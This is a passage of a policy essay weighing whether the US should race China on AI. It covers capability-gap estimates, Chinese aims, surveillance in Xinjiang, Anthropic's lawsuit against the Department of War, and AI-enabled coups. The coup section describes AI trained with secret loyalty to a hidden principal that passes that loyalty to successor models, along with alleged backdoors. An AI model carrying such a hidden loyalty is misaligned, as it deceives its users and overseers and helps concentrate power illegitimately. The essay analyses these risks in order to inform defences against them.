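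Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in war games, races were destabilising and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change everyone's plans. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

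The invasion risk in the Paris game rose because the moderator judged that it would. That may well have been sensible, but the game was not evidence for it. The same applies to the general finding that races are dangerous. If a game's designers think alignment is difficult, they will probably make a team do a lot of safety research before it can safely build the most powerful systems, and players who rush will cause disasters. Designers who thought alignment was easy would require less research, and the same rush would win the game.

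Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game mainly for teaching, and one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The teams start in something like a race, so the game can't show whether a race would have begun. The findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, who had watched many games but also had their own views about AI risk. The games are more useful for showing what players do with the choices they have. If agreements keep breaking down in the same way, people drafting a real one should pay attention, although someone playing the Chinese government may not behave much like it.

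### Exercises for officials

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, organised a war game in the White House Situation Room about how an AI arms race with China might go, including trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that the results are classified.

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game in which members of two House committees defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the rules. The two sides spread tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and a side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The politicians placed their defences first and spread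 them widely. The agent then concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In later rounds it moved on to software that the Americans had left exposed.

Rules like these favour an attacker who moves second. For example, if each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win them all. CSIS had also trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past Chinese cyber operations, so it was likely to behave like an aggressive hacker. Nobody compared the agent's moves with what Beijing would have done, although CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The game is a good reason to protect ports and logistics software, but it provides little evidence about who would win a race to develop AI.

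RAND's exercises are closer to the choice between racing and slowing down. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. The players act as senior American officials who must advise the president in a crisis. Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the CCP has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for help.

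The players' advice depended on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the crisis and were incompatible with one another.

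So the exercises didn't bring people with different fears to the same policy, and there's no reason to think a real crisis would. But the players in Two Moonshots saw that they were relying on claims they hadn't checked. They had to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was believable and whether the American company had built AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

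## How far ahead the United States is and whether China is racing

Estimates of the American lead published since April 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, even though anyone with enough chips can test China's open-weight models. People disagree even more about what China is trying to achieve.

### Measuring the gap

One recent estimate of the American lead is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and counts the days since a closed model, one whose developer keeps its parameters private, first scored as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored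 368.

A gap measured this way grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that customers could already use the model on 23 October, so the gap would be 52 days counted from then.

The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one score, with a separate version for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model in October, at 160. That score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The best American models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores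 come from only a few tests.

Anthropic's researchers found a slightly shorter gap for the same model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic is an interested party, but Epoch's scores for the two models are also close, at 160 and 165. Much of the difference between Anthropic's five months and Epoch's six or seven is because Anthropic counted from September and Epoch from October.

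The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. CAISI (2026) uses which tasks each model solves to estimate how hard the tasks are and how able the models are, then looks for the American model that matches the Chinese model in ability. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held.

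| Tester and ability | Chinese model | Date of the American model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | September 2026 | 3 months in December |
| UK AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 4 months at launch |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking | GLM-5.3 | March to April 2026 | 6 to 7 months in October |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months at launch |
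| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | February 2026 | 4 months at launch |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2025 | 8 months at launch |

Raschka's and Epoch's figures suggest that China is further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The difference may have more to do with the tests than with the models.

Over a longer period the gap has been fairly stable. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

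### Why the true lead is uncertain

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, scoring 96% or 97% while GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44% on an unpublished CAISI test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

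There are a few possible reasons for this. A developer can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. Public questions can end up in a model's training data. And a test on which every good model gets a nearly perfect score can't show which is better. CAISI is part of the US government, which would welcome evidence of an American lead, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly, and the result on the unpublished test is hard to dismiss.

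A small percentage gap can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, the month CAISI tested V4 Pro, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. CAISI's ability scores were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, which means that if GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance.

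Even with perfect tests, the gap in months could be measured in more than one way. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that scores jump with each new release, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the next American model up gives a different gap from comparing it with the next one down, and scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's progress and measure the distance between the lines.

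People quickly lost sight of all this in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though the article acknowledged that American companies had stronger models on the way. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Alibaba, which had also just released a model, owns the newspaper.) *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out the next day. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine, it never managed to run its own code, which the best American models did 20 times on average. Raschka later calculated that Kimi K3 was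 95 days behind when its parameters were released.

All these figures compare models that people outside the company can use. Companies also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these may have reached a given score earlier. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners is a reason to think American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, which gain customers by publishing their models. But this is a guess, and a Chinese company could keep a model secret too. Unreleased models matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because long before customers see a model, the company can use it to help build the next one.

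Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also makes it less certain what the gap shows. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution scholar's testimony to a House committee, says that copying from American models improves Chinese ones only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers have made genuine innovations. But to the extent that Chinese companies do copy, the gap measures how quickly they can follow American ones. Even if they are only three months behind, they may progress much more slowly without American models to copy.

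A range of three to eight months is a safer estimate of the American lead in released models than any single figure. Dan Wang's slightly longer estimate is a reasonable guess if private models are included. The evidence here does not support a lead of years or the claim that the lead has disappeared.

### Other ways to be ahead

America's advantage in compute is much larger than its lead in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is close to Wang's estimate of seven to one. Even if two countries had equally good models, one that could run seven times as many copies would have an advantage.

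The spending is just as lopsided. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Z.ai, whose models have come close to the frontier in hacking, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. It's impressive that Chinese companies have kept up on so little. Whether they can continue depends more on economics than on ability, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues about open models in general.

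Which country leads in adoption depends on the measure. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China is also ahead in open-weight models. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi. But American companies earn far more from their models because they charge for them, while free Chinese models spread the country's technology without funding its next generation.

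China leads in robotics, at least in numbers. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese robot makers can buy motors, batteries and sensors from the industries that supply electric cars and phones. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, but doubts they can scale up production as China can.

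China is far ahead in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has built as much capacity as the whole American grid has. About 80% of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which produce well below their capacity on average, so the figure somewhat overstates the added supply. Cheap power also helps to make up for Chinese chips that use more of it. But Chinese AI companies are held back today by a shortage of chips rather than electricity, while America is worried about power for its data centres. If China solved its chip problem before America solved its power problem, the ratio of seven to one could shrink quickly.

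### What China is trying to win

Chan told Congress flatly that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. That agrees with what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded in 2025. But they are all outsiders inferring Beijing's intentions, so it helps to look at what people in China have said and done.

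The Chinese government's main plan for AI focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" programme, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets no target for AGI. A few months earlier, Xi Jinping had told a Politburo study session that AI development should be oriented towards applications, and that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

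Some official statements suggest otherwise. In April 2023 the Politburo said China should take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean existing general-purpose AI, so it is unclear which the Politburo meant. The same year Song-Chun Zhu, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, urged the government to treat AGI as a modern "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The government has not publicly launched a similar programme for AGI.

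China's companies are more ambitious than its government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. These statements deserve the same scepticism as Sam Altman's, because promising superintelligence helps a company raise money. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

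Other people at the same companies doubt that they can win. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said in January 2026 that there was less than a 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones in the next three to five years. He complained that OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. This use of compute is roughly what one would expect from a country whose government cares most about adoption.

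State funding shows a similar pattern. The government's new venture capital fund is worth $138 billion, but Chan lists robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target. He does describe China's drive to make chips without foreign help as "Manhattan Project-like". That drive is ambiguous evidence, because a country would want its own supply of chips for phones, cars and weapons even if it had no plans to build superintelligence, and would need one even more if it were planning to race.

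The military evidence is ambiguous too. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Chan says the army and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American security. But nearly every large army wants better drones and hackers, and it can want them without wanting superintelligence. China's military interest in AI is poor evidence that it is racing to AGI, though it is a good reason to worry about Taiwan.

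In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which a company had dismissed a map-data collector because AI could do his job. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and so couldn't push the cost onto the worker. A government that publicises rulings like this is worried that AI will cause unemployment and willing to make automation slightly more expensive to limit job losses. But the case concerns quite ordinary AI, and it doesn't follow that the same government would hold back an AI laboratory.

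Chinese officials may also have a reason to play down their ambitions, since racing openly would bring tighter American controls. Their plans would be weak evidence if their spending contradicted them, but so far it doesn't.

A serious race would also be hard to hide, because it would need a lot of chips in one place. *Red Lines* counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, and they split China's limited compute. If five American companies shared America's 72% of the world's compute equally, each would have about 14%. If Beijing forced Chinese companies to pool their 10%, a single Chinese project would not be far behind each of those American companies, but it would leave no compute to serve Chinese customers. Seizing chips from Alibaba and Moonshot for a national project would be a much clearer sign of a race than a speech about AGI, and American intelligence would have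 a fair chance of noticing it.

This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the Chinese government, for now, mostly wants to use AI. The government could change its mind faster than the United States could change its policy. Views within China also vary. In October 2025, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it.

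### Why the answer matters

If China isn't racing, the United States could provoke it into starting. It has arguably done something similar with chips. Chan says that the American restrictions of 2019 to 2023 shocked the Chinese leadership into making self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the restrictions seem to have made that goal far more urgent. Cutting China off is different from simply developing AI faster, though, so this history is better evidence that China reacts to restrictions than that it would react to a quicker release of the next Claude or GPT.

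America can slow down only so much without losing its lead, even if China has no interest in a race, because Chinese companies have followed closely for years whatever Beijing's aims. If China keeps its present pace, the extra time gained before it catches up equals America's lead, however America spreads out the slowdown. For example, if America is six months ahead and halves its pace, China draws level after 12 months. America makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains six months for safety work. If America stops completely, China draws level after six months, and America again gains six.

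That is less time than either Amodei or Lifland wants. But the calculation assumes that China would progress just as fast with nobody to copy from, which is probably too pessimistic. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needed 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

China's aims also affect what happens after it catches up. Following costs less than leading, so if America stopped advancing the frontier, a Chinese government that mainly wanted AI in its factories and hospitals might see little reason to spend far more to move past it. But a government that wanted superintelligence would see its best chance to build it first. Whatever the government wanted, DeepSeek or Alibaba might try to go on alone with the chips they had, without waiting for Beijing to decide.

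## What Chinese or American control of AI would be like

The case for racing depends heavily on how much worse a Chinese-led future would be than an American-led one. There is some better evidence on this than the general impressions of the two countries that people usually rely on. Economists have measured what facial recognition did for the Chinese police, and a legal fight in 2026 showed what the American government wants from AI and how it treats a company that refuses.

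### What AI has done for the Chinese police

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

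Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something normally varies), its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and his co-authors got around this by working out which local weather conditions made protests more likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The same conditions caused less unrest where the police already had a lot of facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half if the police had also bought surveillance cameras. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, so better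 local government is unlikely to explain the result.

A quarter is a lot for the technology of the 2010s. But the estimate isn't very precise, and in some versions of the analysis it narrowly misses statistical significance. Most of these incidents were also too small to threaten the CCP, and Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Two of their other findings are relevant to whether AI could keep a dictatorship in power. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is early evidence for Anthropic's claim that AI could free dictators from depending on human enforcers, though so far it has replaced only a few. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary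 businesses. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have funded innovation, whereas Caplan thought repressive governments tend to fall behind technologically.

### Xinjiang

The CCP has gone furthest in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. The main results of *AI-tocracy* leave out contracts signed by provincial governments. These contracts make up almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, so the results aren't a good guide to what happened there.

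Leaked documents and police software show how China has used automated surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that Xinjiang's police used with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and picked out people for investigation. People could attract attention by using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. According to a bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for what they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities might amount to crimes against humanity.

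This is the best evidence that the CCP would use more powerful AI cruelly. The platform was crude by today's standards, and the regional government had to recruit tens of thousands of extra police to act on the lists it produced. Better AI would have made the same campaign cheaper, and nothing about the campaign suggests that its organisers would have refused to use it.

### Language models and exports

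Language models can read and judge what people write, work that used to require human readers. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples that someone had prepared so that a language model could flag sensitive Chinese posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. That October, OpenAI said it had banned an account, probably linked to the Chinese government, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a tool for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in publicising such cases. Neither case shows how well the tools work, but one would expect both from a government that had already built the platform in Xinjiang.

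OpenAI could ban that user because they had chosen an American model. Someone who wanted the same help could now download Kimi or Qwen, and no company could take their copy away, so America's lead does little to stop this kind of repression.

Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology abroad. Beraja and his co-authors counted 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies and found that winning a security contract after unrest tripled the chance that a company would begin exporting. In a separate 2023 working paper, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy this technology from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in purchases of American AI.

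Chinese companies aren't the only ones selling surveillance technology. *AI-tocracy* uses a list of surveillance deals, compiled for the Carnegie Endowment, that includes a German company selling to China and an Israeli one selling to Brazil's police. If Chinese companies dominated the market, some governments would probably find repression cheaper and easier. But they would still be doing it for their own reasons, and Beijing would not be ruling their countries.

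### The limits on American power

An American president faces limits that the head of the CCP does not. The constitution limits presidents to two terms, the states run elections, Congress controls spending, and judges can overrule the government. Xi Jinping had China's presidential term limit abolished in 2018. Nobody knows how well the American limits would work once a president had very powerful AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was an early test of some of them.

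*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

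On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to the military, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

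Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin also pointed out that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

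A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both judges in the majority were Trump appointees. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to.

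The government's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Unlike the president, Amodei is not elected. A company veto over the army would also be a dangerous concentration of power, and Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't want one is not a safeguard.

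But Hegseth was free to buy from another company, as Lin agreed, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Instead, Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military, because it wouldn't agree to let the government use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. People who trust the American government with superintelligence should find that worrying.

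They can also take some comfort from the fact that Anthropic has since won one case, is still fighting the other, and never stopped criticising the policy in public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, shows that 149 former judges, a group of retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs in the case. Alibaba probably couldn't sue the Chinese army and win. When its founder, Jack Ma, angered the CCP, Chinese authorities detained him for months, as Beraja and his co-authors note in a footnote.

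The dispute also showed that some of the protections are weak. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract. The company can't see what the military asks Claude to do, and it can't change or switch off a model once the military has it. The department's promise to stick to lawful uses rules out only what the law already prohibits, and if Anthropic is right that the law has gaps, Congress would have to fill them.

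Ratings of American democracy have also fallen. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave the United States 94 for 2010 and 84 for 2024, while China scored 9 in 2024. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 the following February. These ratings are opinions, and many of the people who give them dislike Trump, but a drop of 12 points in three months is still large, and so is the gap between America and China.

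### AI-enabled coups

The American system could also fail suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

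Like Anthropic, they start from the fact that even dictators today rely on other people, who may refuse to carry out orders. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's top election official to find him enough votes to win the state. The official refused, but an AI system in the same job might have complied.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. The first is open loyalty to whoever is in charge. A president could get this by replacing officials and soldiers with AI that obeyed the president rather than the law. The second is secret loyalty, in which someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. That model might pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build. The third is exclusive access, in which a few senior people at a company or in government have the most capable AI to themselves and use it to gather power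 until they can take over.

As well as military coups, Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Davidson covers coups by elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on them one by one, and by private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces.

This argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and it is about what could happen, not how likely it is. AI might even make coups harder. Soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders out of fear, so an army of machines that refused every illegal order would be safer than a human one. The outcome depends on whom developers and governments train the machines to obey, and on whether outsiders can check that training.

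Davidson and colleagues recommend independent checks for secret loyalties, wider access to the most capable models, and rules that make governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The Anthropic dispute suggests that several suppliers may not be enough, because having several offers no protection if every other supplier will sell a model that does whatever the government asks. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and that they had never raised its concerns.

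In its memo about Anthropic, the department raised concerns about hidden biases and backdoors, which are close to what Davidson calls secret loyalty. Lin found nothing to support the accusation. But the concern is reasonable for any AI company, including Anthropic, and is a good reason for the government to inspect all of them by the same rules.

The risk of a coup lowers the value of an American lead more than it lowers the value of a Chinese one. The main reason for wanting America to win is that its government is elected, and a coup would end that. China's leadership is already unelected, so a coup there would replace it with another unelected leadership.

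### The very long run

Someone who expects the winner to shape the future for thousands of years may care less about how the two governments behave today than about what they would eventually become. OscarD (2025) takes this view in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* and concludes that ordinary life under a dominant CCP might be fairly good, but that humanity would probably miss out on most of what it could have achieved.

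There are three arguments that ordinary life under the CCP would be fairly good. First, a government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissent, so it might allow more of it. Second, superintelligence could help central planners avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed tens of millions of people. Third, the persecution of minorities would affect a tiny share of a future population in the trillions, partly because the CCP might have assimilated those minorities by force.

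Moral progress would be lost under Chinese control. Over the past few centuries, people in many countries came to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, usually after somebody argued for an unpopular idea and wasn't silenced. OscarD expects the best possible future to look very different from anything people now believe in, and thinks a society with one official ideology is unlikely to find it. If the future is enormous, the difference between a pretty good one and an excellent one is enormous too. OscarD blames the CCP's system of government rather than Chinese values, because Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is far more liberal.

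The hopeful half of this argument is doubtful. OscarD admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control once they were secure. The Uyghurs were never close to overthrowing the CCP, yet it detained huge numbers of them. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that the CCP might use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than people can. If enforcing conformity takes almost no resources, a government needs only a mild preference for it to do so. The argument is also based on average welfare, with no separate weight given to rights, so anyone who thinks that wiping out a culture is a terrible wrong in itself will rate a CCP-led future much lower.

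The claim about moral progress seems sounder, but it assumes that an American-led future would stay open to new ideas. One reader of OscarD's essay doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI, and thought the West might break up into AI-run enclaves with frightening rules. The reader also worried that Western believers in eternal punishment might act on that belief. Another reader replied with an online survey in which 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans. The survey is weak evidence, because the researchers had to discard almost two-thirds of their whole sample, mostly for careless or dishonest answers, but it does suggest that control of AI by either population would carry some risk.

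Americans also disagree deeply about religion, abortion and how to treat animals. Their system's advantage over China's is that the losing side can keep arguing and sometimes win later. That advantage would disappear if a president or the head of a company used AI to lock in one set of values. The future would then depend on what that person happened to believe, and it's hard to say why an American dictator's beliefs would be much better than a Chinese dictator's.

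Xi Jinping warned in 2021 against a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. That makes him seem unlikely to share AI's wealth more widely than American capitalism would, though some people expect this of a communist government.

### People who live in neither country

Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, asks why they should care which government wins. An American lead wouldn't give them a vote. Even the restrictions that Anthropic fought for were about surveillance of Americans, and its terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

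The United States has a mixed record of using power over other countries. After 1945 it had almost complete power over Japan and western Germany and helped both to become democracies, but it also helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala. China has never had comparable power over distant countries, so there is less to judge it by, but its treatment of Hong Kong is a bad sign. People in Taiwan have good reason to prefer an American lead, though someone in Guatemala might reasonably want neither government to dominate.

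Even so, foreigners get some benefit from American freedoms, because people in other countries are safer when somebody inside the most powerful country can object to what it does. American newspapers can publish leaks about what their government does abroad, as they did in 2013 when they reported its mass collection of foreigners' communications. Voters can also replace a president who starts a disastrous war.

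### How big the difference is

On this evidence, it matters a great deal which country leads as long as American elections and courts still work, and much less if they stop working. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a future led by an accountable government is worth 1, and one led by a permanent dictatorship, Chinese or American, is worth 0.3. Suppose the American government has an 80% chance of staying accountable once it has superintelligence, and the Chinese government has a 5% chance of becoming accountable. An American-led future is then worth 0.86 on average and a Chinese-led one about 0.34, or 39% as much. If the chance that the American government stays accountable falls to 50%, a Chinese-led future is worth 52% as much as an American-led one. In the earlier worked example, racing was the better choice only if that percentage was below 47%, so this change alone would make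 racing the worse choice.

A new leader could also change what Chinese control of AI would be like, as Deng changed China after Mao. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor. If superintelligence arrives before January 2029, the relevant comparison is probably between Xi and Trump. If it arrives in the late 2030s, nobody knows who will be in charge of either country.

Americans have more influence over their own government than over China's. Laws on military AI, checks for secret loyalties and courts that enforce their rulings would all make an American lead more valuable, and none of them requires Beijing's agreement. Someone who wants America to win because it is free has a particularly strong reason to support them.

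## Whether Chinese or American developers are more careful

If American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, an American lead would make people less likely to lose control of AI, whatever one thinks of the two governments. Anthropic makes this claim in *2028*. It grants that more Chinese researchers now worry about AI safety, but thinks Chinese companies' practices still lag behind those of American companies.

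There is good evidence that American companies do more than Chinese companies to stop people misusing their models, but much less evidence that they are better at keeping the models themselves under control. In July 2026, one American company very publicly failed to keep control.

### The record of Chinese companies

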